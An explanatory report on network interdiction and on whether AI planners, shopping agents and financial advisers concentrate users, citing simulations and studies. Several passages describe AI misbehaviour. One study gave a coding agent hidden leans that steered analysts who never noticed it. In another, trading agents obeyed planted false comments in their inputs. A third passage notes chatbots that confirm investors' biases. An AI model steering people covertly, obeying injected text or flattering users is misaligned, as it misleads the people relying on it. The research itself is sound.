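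| 1–4–3–6–7 | 53 | 53 | 103 |
| 1–2–4–7 | 67 | 82 | 67 |
| Best available | 45 | 53 | 67 |

An attacker who can hit one link should choose 1–2, which lengthens the best route from 45 to 53. With two attacks, the worst pair is 2–5 and 3–6, which lengthens it to 67. This pair doesn't include 1–2, so an attacker can't find it by picking the worst link and then adding the next worst. That method would pick 1–2 and then 3–6, which lengthens the best route only to 62.

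This interaction between links makes the problem hard. A computer can easily find the worst single link by removing each link in turn and recalculating the shortest route, but the number of combinations grows rapidly with the number of attacks. Cappanera and Scaparra's largest test network has 996 links, and an attacker can choose five of them in about 8 trillion ways. The general problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika, 2020) traces this result to papers from 1989 and 1998.

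Israeli and Wood's solution is decomposition, which alternates between a simplified attacker's problem and an ordinary shortest-route search. It starts with only a few routes and adds others when users would switch to them. In the small network with two attacks, it could run as follows:

1. Consider only the 45 route. The best attack on it hits 1–2 and 3–6 and lengthens it to 110. But users would switch to 1–2–5–7, which now takes 62. The answer therefore lies between 62 and 110.
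2. Add 1–2–5–7 to the list. The best attack on both routes hits 2–5 and 3–6, and the shorter of the two then takes 95. But users would switch to 1–2–4–7, which takes 67, so the answer lies between 67 and 95.
3. Add 1–2–4–7. No pair of attacks can now push all three routes above 67, so the answer is 67.

The upper limit is valid because leaving out some of the users' routes can only make the attacker look more effective. The lower limit is what a particular attack achieves. Here, the method needed three of the six routes and tested two of the 45 possible pairs of links. Israeli and Wood found that their decomposition algorithms were orders of magnitude faster than solving the whole problem at once.

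### What a link is worth

We can define a link's worth to its users as

length of the best route without the link − length of the best route with it.

The tunnel saves commuters 40 − 30 = 10 minutes. By definition, the time a link saves its users is the time they lose when it closes. A planner that picks the links that save the most time therefore sends its users over the links whose closure would delay them the most. This is no reason to avoid those links, because commuters who know the tunnel is closed before they leave are no worse off than if it had never been built.

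Heavy use alone doesn't make a link critical. If the surface road took 31 minutes instead of 40, the tunnel would save each commuter only one minute. Closing it would add 1,000 minutes of travel in total if all 1,000 commuters used it and the extra traffic didn't slow the surface road. Closing a mountain road that 50 people use would add 6,000 minutes if the detour took each of them two hours longer.

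In Cappanera and Scaparra's network, everyone uses the same five links when there is no attack. Link 1–2 is worth 8, while the other four are worth only 2 each because the route 1–2–5–7 avoids them and is almost as short. A planner who had only traffic counts could not tell the five links apart.

Traffic counts can also miss the importance of a backup. Nobody uses link 2–5 on an ordinary day, and losing it alone adds nothing to the best route. But once 3–6 is gone, losing 2–5 adds 20, raising the best route from 47 to 67. The increases from losing each link alone total only 2, while losing both adds 22.

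Backups help most when they have no links in common. If an attacker can hit two links and users have three routes that share none, at least one route must survive. In *Shortest Path Interdiction and Solution Diversity*, Engelhardt uses such sets of routes to calculate upper limits on the damage from any number of attacks. In the small network, the routes 1–2–5–7, 1–3–6–7 and 1–4–7 share no links, and the longest takes 75. Two attacks therefore can't leave users with a best route longer than 75, and the true worst case is 67. In Engelhardt's tests on random grids and the road network of Rome, the gap between the limit and the true worst case averaged about 10%.

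A link's value also varies between users. A truck that is too heavy for the surface road loses more from a tunnel closure than a car does. Busam and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to delay two users with different travel times over the same links. Often no single attack is worst for both, and the number of attacks that trade off one user's delay against the other's can grow exponentially with the size of the network. A planner with many kinds of users may therefore have no single list of critical links.

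### Which links to protect

Suppose the network's operator can protect two links so that attacks on them have no effect. Cappanera and Scaparra show that protecting the two links the attacker would otherwise hit can be a poor defense.

| Protected links | Attacker's best reply | Best route left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2–5 and 3–6 | 67 |
| 2–5 and 3–6 | 1–2 and 1–4 | 60 |
| 1–2 and 3–6 | 2–4 and 5–7 | 47 |

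Protecting 2–5 and 3–6 leaves 1–2 open to attack, and both shortest routes begin with that link. If the operator protects 1–2 and 3–6 instead, those two routes share no unprotected link. Three unprotected links remain on the 45 route, but an attack on any of them adds only 1 or 2. If the attacker hit two of them, users would switch to 1–2–5–7, which takes 47. Even a third attack would raise the best route only to 49.

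Still, a useful defense must protect at least one link in the worst attack, because otherwise the attacker can carry out that attack unchanged. Cappanera and Scaparra's algorithm therefore finds the worst attack, tries protecting each of its links, and finds the attacker's best reply in each case. With two attacks and two protected links, it has to solve at most seven attack problems, although there are 45 ways to choose which links to protect. In tests on networks with up to 227 junctions, the fastest version solved 85% of the problems in under a minute. On medium-sized networks, though, each additional attack made the computation about ten times longer.

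The forest designer put firebreaks where sparks had landed in the past, but the operator can decide which links to protect without a record of past attacks. The operator needs only the length of each link, the delay an attack would cause and the number of links an attacker could hit. These can also be hard to know, but a long period without attacks does not make any link look safe.

The operator can also prepare alternatives instead of strengthening links. Klaus (2014), in *Network Design for Reliability and Resilience to Attack*, analyzes a defender who chooses a set of routes knowing that an attacker will then destroy some of their links. The defender wants the shortest surviving route to be as short as possible, so a route that is never the fastest on an ordinary day can still be worth including.

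### When users have already set out

In Israeli and Wood's model, users choose a route after the attack. In the tunnel example, commuters who hear about a closure before they leave take the surface road and lose 10 minutes. Those who have already committed to the tunnel take 90 minutes instead of 30, so they lose 60.

Which road the planner should recommend depends on whether commuters find out about closures in time. If the tunnel closes on a share *p* of days and everyone finds out in time, the average trip takes 30 + 10*p* minutes, which is less than the other road's 40 minutes unless the tunnel is always shut. The earlier rule, that the tunnel is better only if it closes on fewer than one day in six, assumes that commuters get no warning. If half of them find out in time, a closure adds an average of 35 minutes to the trip, and the tunnel remains the better choice up to a closure rate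 of about 29%.

The most damaging single link to attack can also depend on whether users can still switch routes. In the small network, it is 3–6 for users committed to the shortest route and 1–2 for those who can still switch. An attack on 3–6 lengthens the trip from 45 to 95 for committed users, but only to 47 for the others.

When users can't reroute, heavy use makes a link critical. The total harm is the number of people on the link times the delay each one faces, and a good alternative nearby doesn't reduce that harm.

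Gutfraind, Hagberg and Pan (2009), in *Optimal Interdiction of Unreactive Markovian Evaders*, studied travelers who don't react, such as fleeing bank robbers who don't know where the police have put roadblocks. The robbers move through the network at random, with known probabilities of taking each link, and the police try to maximize the chance of catching them. This problem is also NP-hard, but adding one roadblock at a time, always where it most increases that chance, achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible chance.

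The guarantee holds because each new roadblock helps less when others are already in place, since those catch some of the robbers it would stop. When users can reroute, an attack may instead do more harm if another has come before it. For example, an attack on 2–5 does no harm by itself, but it adds 20 to the trip after an attack on 3–6.

Someone who has to commit to a route can at least choose one with short detours. Busam and colleagues mention a method for ambulances that considers both the length of a route and the longest detour the driver would face if something blocked it.

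### Attackers and accidents

An attacker picks the worst combination of links, while a storm or landslide hits links regardless of how many people use them. We can compare the two in the small network by assuming that accidents are equally likely on all ten links and cause the same delays as attacks.

| Number of links hit | Average increase in the best route, random accidents | Increase from the worst attack |
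|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 22 |

The worst attack on two links does about six times as much harm as the average pair of accidents, and only three of the 45 pairs add more than 10. A planner who prepares for the worst attack but faces only accidents may therefore spend too much on protection. In this case, though, the better defense against the attacker, protecting 1–2 and 3–6, is also better against accidents. It cuts the average increase from two accidents to 0.9, compared with 2.6 for protecting 2–5 and 3–6.

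Cappanera and Scaparra recommend reliability models for natural hazards and game theory for deliberate attacks, because an attacker can adapt to the defense. An attacker can also respond to the planner's recommendations, since sending everyone through one tunnel makes it a more tempting target.

A traveler who always takes the best route can also reveal it to an attacker. Ketkov and Prokopyev modeled an attacker who starts with little knowledge of the network, watches which route a traveler takes in each round, and blocks the links found so far whose loss would do the most damage. In their simulations, travelers who planned ahead and sometimes took a longer route did better over time than those who always took the shortest one available. This is one argument for varying the routes a planner recommends.

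### The detour around Hormuz

The Strait of Hormuz shows what can happen when the attacker keeps acting after users have rerouted. By 3 December 2026, ship crossings visible to trackers had fallen to 6% of their prewar level of roughly 138 a day, or about eight a day, according to Joint Maritime Information Center figures in EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026). Other trackers use prewar averages as low as 85 a day, probably because they count different kinds of ship.

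Ships already inside the Gulf have no way out except the strait, while those waiting outside can leave to pick up cargo elsewhere. On 22 October, hormuz.now's *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?* (2026) listed 504 ships waiting outside and 142 more stationary inside. Hilotin's *Six months into the Iran war, Hormuz is still a chokepoint* reported in August that thousands of seafarers were stranded.

Ships that kept sailing through the Strait of Hormuz moved to the southern side. For most of a year, shipowners' rule had been to stay away from the Iranian side. By July that route was no longer safe, according to *The Southern Route Through Hormuz Is No Longer Safe* (Morgan, 2026). Gulf oil producers still rushed shipments through channels close to the Omani coast and transferred the oil in open water in the Gulf of Oman, with US air support.

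Iran responded to the detour in October by warning countries in the region that it would consider any attempt to open new oil export routes hostile, according to a regional official cited in MarineLink's *Iran to Close Hormuz Routes, Risk of Tanker Attack Rises* (2026). The week before, tankers in the strait had suffered more attacks than in any other week of the war. An accident that blocked the usual channel would not have also endangered ships in the new one.

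The Iranian and Omani sides both pass through the same strait, within reach of the same missiles and drones, so a planner that split its ships between them would have gained less protection than it expected. Saudi Arabia's pipeline to the Red Sea port of Yanbu avoids the strait, but at least part of it had also been out of service, since The DeepDraft's *Hormuz Traffic Falls to Two as Iran Offers Seven-Day Reopening* (2026) reported on 23 September that it was restarting. For a time, exporters were short of capacity on both their main route and its backup, much like users of the small network who lose 3–6 and 2–5 together.

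## Do AI planners send many users to the same option?

In the tunnel example, a planner sent all 1,000 commuters the same way. Studies of navigation apps, shopping agents and AI advisers have found that users often converge on the same option, though less completely than in the example.

### Why separate choices converge

A navigation app gathers drivers on one road if it ranks roads using the same data and objective for everyone and always recommends the top road, however small its lead. This happens even though nobody designs the app to do it.

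Suppose two roads take 30 and 31 minutes on average. Each of 1,000 drivers estimates both times from their own experience, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 2 minutes. The chance that a driver picks the faster road is

Φ(1 / (2√2)) = 64%,

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. About 640 drivers take the faster road and 360 the slower one.

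If all 1,000 drivers instead follow an app whose estimates are no better than their own, the app also has a 64% chance of picking the faster road, but they all make the same choice, right or wrong. As long as crowding doesn't slow the roads, the average driver is no better or worse off than before.

More accurate data help the drivers but don't spread them across the two roads. With errors of half a minute, the app picks the faster road 92% of the time. If the second road were only six seconds slower, drivers who relied on their own estimates would split 51 to 49, but the app would still send everyone to one road.

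The drivers would spread out again if they used apps with different data, or if some cared about tolls or scenery instead of time. A service could also deliberately send them on different routes.

### Navigation apps in three Italian cities

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, simulated the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate how many people drive between each pair of districts, and requested routes for those trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. They then ran the trips through a traffic simulator that modeled each city's roads, queues and traffic lights.

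In each run, a randomly chosen share of drivers followed one service's recommendations. To imitate people who know the city imperfectly, the simulation gave the other drivers the route that would be fastest if the travel time on each stretch of road were multiplied by a random number between 1 and 5. Cornacchia and colleagues raised the share of followers from zero to 100% in steps of ten points and repeated each simulation ten times.

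Route diversity, measured as the number of stretches of road that at least one car used, rose slightly at first as more drivers followed the service, by at most about 1%. This was probably because the service sent cars onto roads that the other drivers seldom used, while those drivers still covered the rest. Diversity fell once adoption passed roughly 25% to 50%, depending on the city and the service.

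| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of CO₂ emissions on major roads, no adoption | Share at full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 18% | 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 10% | 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 26% | 34% |

The major roads make up only about 6% of the network. Emissions are a rough guide to traffic, so the last two columns suggest a much larger shift than the first. In Florence, the major roads' share doubled.

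Traffic can concentrate a good deal before the diversity measure starts to fall, because the measure counts every street that at least one car uses. Suppose a city has 1,000 drivers, and one in 100 would choose a particular back street unaided, but the app never recommends it. If half the drivers follow the app, there is still a 99% chance that somebody uses the street. The chance drops to 63% at 90% adoption and to zero at full adoption.

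Using several navigation services hardly spreads drivers out. Different services' routes for the same trips overlapped by 68% to 97%, while a service's routes overlapped with the simulator's own fastest routes by 52% to 63%. When Cornacchia and colleagues let drivers use a mixture of services, the results were similar. They also found the same pattern on an artificial grid where every road had the same speed limit, so the layout of Italian cities can't be the whole explanation.

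Concentration did not always make ordinary traffic worse. In Milan, full adoption of Google Maps or TomTom cut emissions by 19% to 22%. In Rome, where the roads the services recommended already had heavy traffic, emissions rose by as much as 9% with Bing Maps.

These results depend on how the simulation represents people who don't use an app. If real drivers all know the same main road, they are already more concentrated than the simulation's randomized drivers, so apps change less. The results held when Cornacchia and colleagues made the drivers more or less erratic, but every version assumed that drivers' errors are independent. The simulated services also relied on typical traffic. Cornacchia and colleagues think their figures are probably too low because the simulation left out the feedback between recommendations and traffic. But a service with live data can direct drivers away from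 a road that has filled up, which would reduce concentration.

### What shopping agents buy

An AI shopping agent looks through an online store and picks a product for its user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested such agents in a mock store they built, with eight real Amazon listings for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They told the agents to choose something good for a typical person and ran 1,000 trials for each kind of product, shuffling the order of the listings every time.

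The agents did not spread their choices evenly, and some staplers, including the Amazon Basics one, never sold. But different models had different favorites. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. If a third of shoppers used each model, the watch would have about 32% of sales. In this category, having several AI models to choose from spreads users more than having several navigation apps did in Italy.

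The agents also came close to always choosing the top option. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one was 1% cheaper. An agent choosing at random would pick the cheaper listing one time in eight.

| Model | Chose the listing that was 1% cheaper | Chose the listing rated 0.1 stars higher |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 36% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.5% | 71% |
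| GPT-4o | 74% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 100% |

Newer models were usually better at finding the best listing, although Sonnet 4 did worse than its predecessor on ratings. This helps individual shoppers, because older agents often missed savings that required no trade-off, but it also means that a tenth of a star can decide nearly all the sales among otherwise identical products.

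Real products differ in many ways, and Allouah and colleagues estimated how the agents weighed those differences by varying prices, ratings, reviews and labels at random. They used a standard model of choice in which each product has a utility *U* and

probability of choosing product *j* = exp(*U*ⱼ) / Σ exp(*U*ₖ),

with the sum running over all eight products. Under this model, an extra 0.1 stars would raise a product's share from 10% to 15% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 20% with GPT-4.1. An "Overall Pick" label from the store would raise it to 24% and 20%, and to 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A label that every agent sees can therefore move many users to the same product at once.

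Agents also favor some positions on the page. Claude Sonnet 4 was about five times as likely to choose a product when it was in the middle of the top row as when it was in the bottom right corner. Telling the agents to ignore position did not remove the effect. The experiments averaged out this bias by shuffling the page, so a store that shows every agent the same page would probably see more concentrated sales than the experiments found.

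When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares changed even though the products were the same. One Fitbit watch and a Kenmore washing machine each lost about 25 percentage points. A different lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers. The preview had slightly favored the bottom row of the page, while the new version favored the top.

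Newer models replaced all of these long ago, so the market shares are not a guide to what agents buy now. The Gemini update shows how quickly such figures go out of date. The agents also had to choose in one step from a page of eight products, without opening any of them.

### Users who want different things

Allouah and colleagues' main instruction described no particular shopper, which makes agents more likely to pick the same product. An agent that knows its user can choose differently. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products of different quality and an agent that knows how much each consumer will pay for quality. Suppose three kettles have quality scores of 10, 7 and 4 and cost $60, $30 and $10. An agent that optimizes perfectly for each shopper would buy the first kettle for someone who values each point of quality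 at $12, the second for someone who values it at $8, and the third for someone who values it at $4.

Following users' preferences spreads out their choices only as far as those preferences differ. When Allouah and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to put price first, a 10% price cut raised a product's odds of being chosen by 165%, compared with about 18% without that instruction. If most users ask for the cheapest acceptable product, an agent that follows their wishes will concentrate them more than one that hasn't been told their preferences.

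Agents can also adapt to users in an unhelpful way. Damm, Bauer and colleagues (2026) found in *The double-edged mind* that people can prompt a chatbot to confirm what they want to believe about investing. This would keep users from all choosing the same option, but only by leaving each of them with their own mistakes.

### Do people follow the recommendation?

The simulated drivers in Italy always obeyed the app. Real users can ignore advice, which limits how far a planner can concentrate them.

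Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professional data analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. The analysts worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. The task took about an hour and the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, according to Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

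The task included four analytical decisions that each had two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of measuring crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. Without the analysts' knowledge, a coin flip determined which answer the agent favored each time. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

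The analysts chose the answer the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, its lean made them 53 percentage points more likely to switch. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent. People who follow the same agent may therefore not realize why they agree with one another.

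The coin flips gave different analysts different advice. In ordinary use, copies of one model would probably lean the same way on the same question. Suppose that unaided experts would split evenly between two answers, so that any two of them agree half the time. If 86% instead follow a common lean, the chance that two agree is

0.86² + 0.14² = 76%.

For all four decisions, assuming they are independent, the chance that two experts make identical choices rises from 6% to 33%.

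The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its lean on that decision shifted the analysts by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). However, its leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory.

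The trial is small, and Anthropic conducted it on its own product. Cornelißen also reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. The effect on the analytical decisions is too large for these problems to easily explain, but it is less clear how far the effect applies elsewhere. The analysts had no strong reason to resist, because both answers were defensible and the cooperative was fictional. Someone choosing where to put their own savings may resist more.

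### Investors who followed AI advice into index funds

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses data on the real savings of customers of a US wealth management platform, which introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link customers' conversations with the assistant to their later trades. Baldinger compared how portfolios changed after customers began using the assistant with how they changed among customers who hadn't yet begun.

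Using the assistant raised investment in index funds, which hold all or much of a market, by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. This reduced the expected return that investors gave up by diversifying too little for the risk they took, by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for people with the least diversified portfolios. Baldinger's comparison can't fully rule out that people turned to the assistant when they already planned to reorganize their investments.

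Other studies find that AI gives sensible advice about whole portfolios. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, report that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead more people to hold diversified stock funds and larger savings buffers, and to hold fewer stocks as they age. Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, asked 32 models to advise 64 invented investors and found that the models generally adjusted the risk to the investor. These results suggest that the models don't tell everyone to buy whatever did best last year.

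But AI can give that kind of advice when people ask it to pick stocks. *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) collected daily recommendations from several models. The portfolios were poorly diversified and favored large companies and stocks that had recently risen. The models chose stocks mainly by how much media attention the companies received, and they all share that source of data. According to ThinkAdvisor (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all recommended only a few assets. The two sets of results are compatible if the advice depends on whether a user asks which stocks to buy or how to invest their savings.

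Index funds don't remove user concentration, however. They spread each person's money over many companies, but everyone then owns the same fund. The table compares users who hold different randomly chosen stocks with users who all hold the index. It assumes that the market has a volatility of 16%, and that each stock moves one for one with the market but also has risk of its own, with a standard deviation of 30%.

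| Each user holds | Volatility | Correlation between two users' returns | Average loss if the market falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stock | 34% | 0.22 | 30% |
| Ten stocks | 19% | 0.74 | 30% |
| An index fund | 16% | 1.00 | 30% |

Moving users into the fund makes their holdings more alike and also makes each user safer. In a crash, the group loses no more on average than it would have with individual stocks. Concentrating commuters in the tunnel, by contrast, raised their total loss on a day it closed. So a planner can give everyone the same answer without making the group more fragile, if that answer is no more exposed than the alternatives.

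An index fund doesn't always meet that condition. Most funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, so they put the most money into the companies whose prices have risen furthest. *We're All AI Investors Now, and That's Risky* (2026), an opinion column in Advisor Perspectives, argues that hopes for AI have driven the US stock market so high that everyone who owns shares is now betting on AI. Suppose AI companies make up 40% of the market's value but only 10% of its companies, and their shares fall by half while the others stay the same. The index would lose 20%, while a portfolio with equal amounts in every company would lose 5%. Still, a person who used to own a few fashionable technology stocks would have lost more with those than with the index.

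### Are the favored options also the fragile ones?

These studies mostly measure where users go, and a crowded option isn't necessarily fragile. Cornacchia and colleagues asked the navigation services for routes under typical conditions because their simulation could not include accidents or roadworks. Their results therefore don't show whether the major roads that gained traffic are the ones whose closure would delay drivers most. Their method could help answer this if they closed a major road and compared the extra travel time with and without the apps.

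In the shopping experiments, a buyer whose favorite stapler disappears can choose one of the other seven, so concentration does buyers little harm. Sellers are more fragile, because a company that makes most of its sales through one AI model can lose them when the developer updates the model, even if the company's product and price stay the same. Buyers would face a comparable risk only if the popular product had a hidden defect, such as a battery that fails after two years, because many of them would then discover it at the same time.

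The stock recommendations that Carlin and colleagues studied come closest to the pattern in the café model, because a stock's recent rise may partly reflect conditions that favored it. The recommended portfolios did not clearly outperform stocks with similar characteristics, so there is little sign that the models were finding stocks of unusual quality instead. But researchers would need to follow the picks through a reversal of those conditions to show that they are fragile.

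## What happens when conditions change for a crowd of users at once?

In the tunnel example so far, each commuter's delay has not depended on how many others were delayed. In markets and on busy roads, users can make one another's losses worse by selling at the same time or crowding onto the same detour.

### Why shared errors do not cancel out

Suppose that *N* investors each buy too many or too few shares. Their errors average zero and have variance *σ*², and any two investors' errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*²:

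[*Nσ*² + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρσ*²] / *N*² = (1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*².

The first term on the right shrinks toward zero as more investors join. The second does not depend on *N*, so the sum cannot fall below it.

Even a small correlation between users' errors matters in a large crowd. Take *N* = 1 million investors whose errors each have a standard deviation of $100. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and their total has a standard deviation of $100,000. If the correlation *ρ* between each pair of errors is just 0.01, the total has a standard deviation of about $10 million. The crowd's average error then varies as much as the average of about 100 independent investors, because the effective number of independent investors approaches 1/*ρ* as *N* grows.

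The formula applies to any behavior that users share, mistaken or not. The floor's effect on a market therefore depends on what the users have in common.

### Language models that trade alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the correlation between language models' trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied the gap between a stock's price and its fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they averaged five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of the trade that a straight-line response to the price gap explained. They then compared the remainders across models.

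The leftover part had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging more models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so averaging a large group of them reduces the variance about as much as averaging two independent models.

The correlation was higher between more capable models. A regression on each pair's average capability, and on whether the two models came from the same company, accounted for 47% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Coming from the same company made no significant difference.

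This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 independent observations. The leftover part also includes sensible reactions to the trend and the analysts' views. Two capable models that interpret an analyst's view correctly will agree, while a weak model's erratic answers won't match any other model's. A high correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models share mistakes.

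In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary test questions. Across 27,842 questions, models failed together much more often than chance would predict, with a median agreement score of 0.498. After adjustment for question difficulty, the median correlation was −0.018. This suggests that models often fail together because some questions are hard for all of them, though the paper is a briefing from a small research site with an AI co-author and needs confirmation. Users who act on the wrong answers are still harmed at the same time.

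Ross and colleagues also put models into a simulated market with a single stock. Its fair value started at 100, jumped to 120 a third of the way through and fell to 90 at the two-thirds mark. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model that received a noisy signal of the fair value.

The price stayed closer to fair value as models replaced more of the random traders. When models did all the trading, the average gap between price and fair value was 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the least capable of the three, did best because it traded most aggressively in response to a gap of a given size. In this test, shared behavior helped the market adjust to two abrupt changes because the agents had sound information about them.

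When the agents shared false information, however, the average gap between price and value grew with their share of the market, until it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. In each round, every agent read in eight comments that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high and that the agent should trade on a lower figure.

For example, when the fair value rose from 100 to 120, an agent that marked it down by 27.5% would value it at 87 and sell at 100 when it should have bought. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders moved the price toward fair value, compared with 54% for Haiku and 68% for Gemini. When the commentary was mixed, with no overall direction, all three models' orders moved the price toward fair value 100% of the time.

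The false comments contained instructions, so the experiment partly measured how obedient the agents were. It shows that a shared falsehood can mislead a whole market. But because each market contained only one language model, it doesn't test whether correlation between different models causes harm or whether mixing models would help.

### Selling rules and the number of providers

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) tested a mix of providers in a simulation of thousands of clients, each with an agent that divides the client's savings between 20 US stocks and cash. The agents follow fixed rules and are not language models. The stock returns come from reshuffled blocks of real data from 1990 to 2022.

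Each agent's opinions about the stocks have a part that all AI models share, a part specific to its provider and a part specific to its client. With many clients, the effective number of independent opinions is

1 / {(1 − *h*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)*H*]},

where *h* is the client-specific share of the variance, *c* is the correlation between different providers' models, and *H* is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. Kohli sets *h* at 0.4, *c* at 0.48 and *H* at 0.66, which reflects one provider's 80% share of chatbot use in September 2026. The result is 2.0. Spreading clients over an unlimited number of providers would raise it only to 3.5, while raising the client-specific share to 0.8 would raise it to about 6.

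The agents also follow automatic selling rules. Half of the agents reduce their clients' stock holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% cut those holdings by half after a 15% loss. These rules make sense for one client, but when many agents follow them, they all sell at the same time.

Such selling can feed on itself. Suppose each 1% fall in prices triggers sales that push prices down by another *κ*%. Those sales trigger more, and the total fall is

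1 + *κ* + *κ*² + … = 1 / (1 − *κ*)

percent. If *κ* is 0.5, the fall doubles, and if it is 0.8, the fall is five times as large. In Kohli's main simulations this feedback was weak. Most of the damage came from agents that reacted to the same rise in volatility at once.

Kohli measures the damage as the five-day market-wide fall caused by the agents' own trades in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5%, and 2.16% at 15%. A conventional automated adviser with the same opinions, but with monthly reviews staggered across clients, caused a fall about half to two-thirds as large. The agents barely changed the market's overall volatility, so a regulator who watched only volatility would have missed the problem.

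The table shows how much various changes affected this measure when agents managed 5% of the market.

| Change | Effect on the worst agent-driven falls |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers instead of one dominant one | no effect (±5%) |
| Client-specific share of opinions raised from 0.4 to 0.8 | +6% |
| Large random errors added to agents' opinions | +12% |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% |
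| A cap on the agents' combined trading on busy days | −35% |
| Different settings for each client's selling rules | −52% |
| Slower trades, the cap and varied settings together | −63% |

Changing the number of providers had no effect because opinions mostly move money between stocks, while the selling rules move it out of the market. Giving clients' rules different settings keeps each client protected but stops the agents from all selling on the same day. The combined measures had no measurable cost to clients, whereas adding random errors cost them up to 2.3% a year in risk-adjusted returns because the agents traded far more.

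The number of providers did matter when a single provider failed. A false pessimistic signal to the dominant provider's agents lowered the market by 1.05%, while the same signal to one of ten equal providers lowered it by 0.19%. When the signal reached every provider, the market fell by a little over 1.2%, both with a dominant provider and with ten equal ones.

Kohli also added the agents to past crises. With 10% of the market, they would have deepened the fast crash of 2020 by 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the combined measures. In the slower decline of 2008, they would have made the market's low 1.5 points shallower. The agents sold early in that crisis and had started buying again before the market reached its low.

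### Why the two simulations differ

According to both papers, the number of providers is a poor guide to the number of independent decisions. Kohli took the correlation of 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent evidence for this.

Ross and colleagues emphasize the danger of similarity between capable models, while Kohli emphasizes the danger of the selling rules. Much of this difference comes from how many stocks the agents can buy. Any shared opinion moves the whole market when there is only one stock, but with 20 stocks, an opinion that favors one company over another leaves the overall market almost unchanged. When Kohli's agents all received false bad news, however, the whole market fell, much as Ross and colleagues would expect.

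Kohli's result also depends on how many agents have selling rules, and there is little data yet on how AI-managed portfolios trade. If few agents used such rules, varying the settings would achieve less. The reduction was 63%, and it stayed between 59% and 70% when Kohli changed other assumptions, such as how strongly trades move prices.

Neither simulation includes investors who buy when prices fall too far, and such investors could make real falls smaller. But the professional traders who normally stand ready to buy can withdraw in a crisis. When Kohli assumed that they withdrew more sharply, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the combined measures, and none did with them.

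### Five days in August 2007

Something similar happened to hedge funds that used statistical models to pick stocks. These funds buy some stocks and bet against others, so that a rise or fall in the whole market hardly affects them. In the second week of August 2007, several of the most successful ones suffered record losses. Press reports put their month-to-date losses at 5% to 30%.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' holdings, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same kind. Each day it buys stocks that did worse than average the day before and bets against those that did better. The table shows the strategy's returns with one dollar of purchases and one dollar of bets against stocks for every dollar of capital, and with four dollars of each, which Khandani and Lo thought was closer to what funds were doing.

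| Day | $1 on each side | $4 on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In 2006, the version of the strategy with a dollar long and a dollar short had daily returns with a standard deviation of only 0.52%. The S&P 500 rose on both the Tuesday and the Wednesday, so a fall in the market can't explain the first losses.

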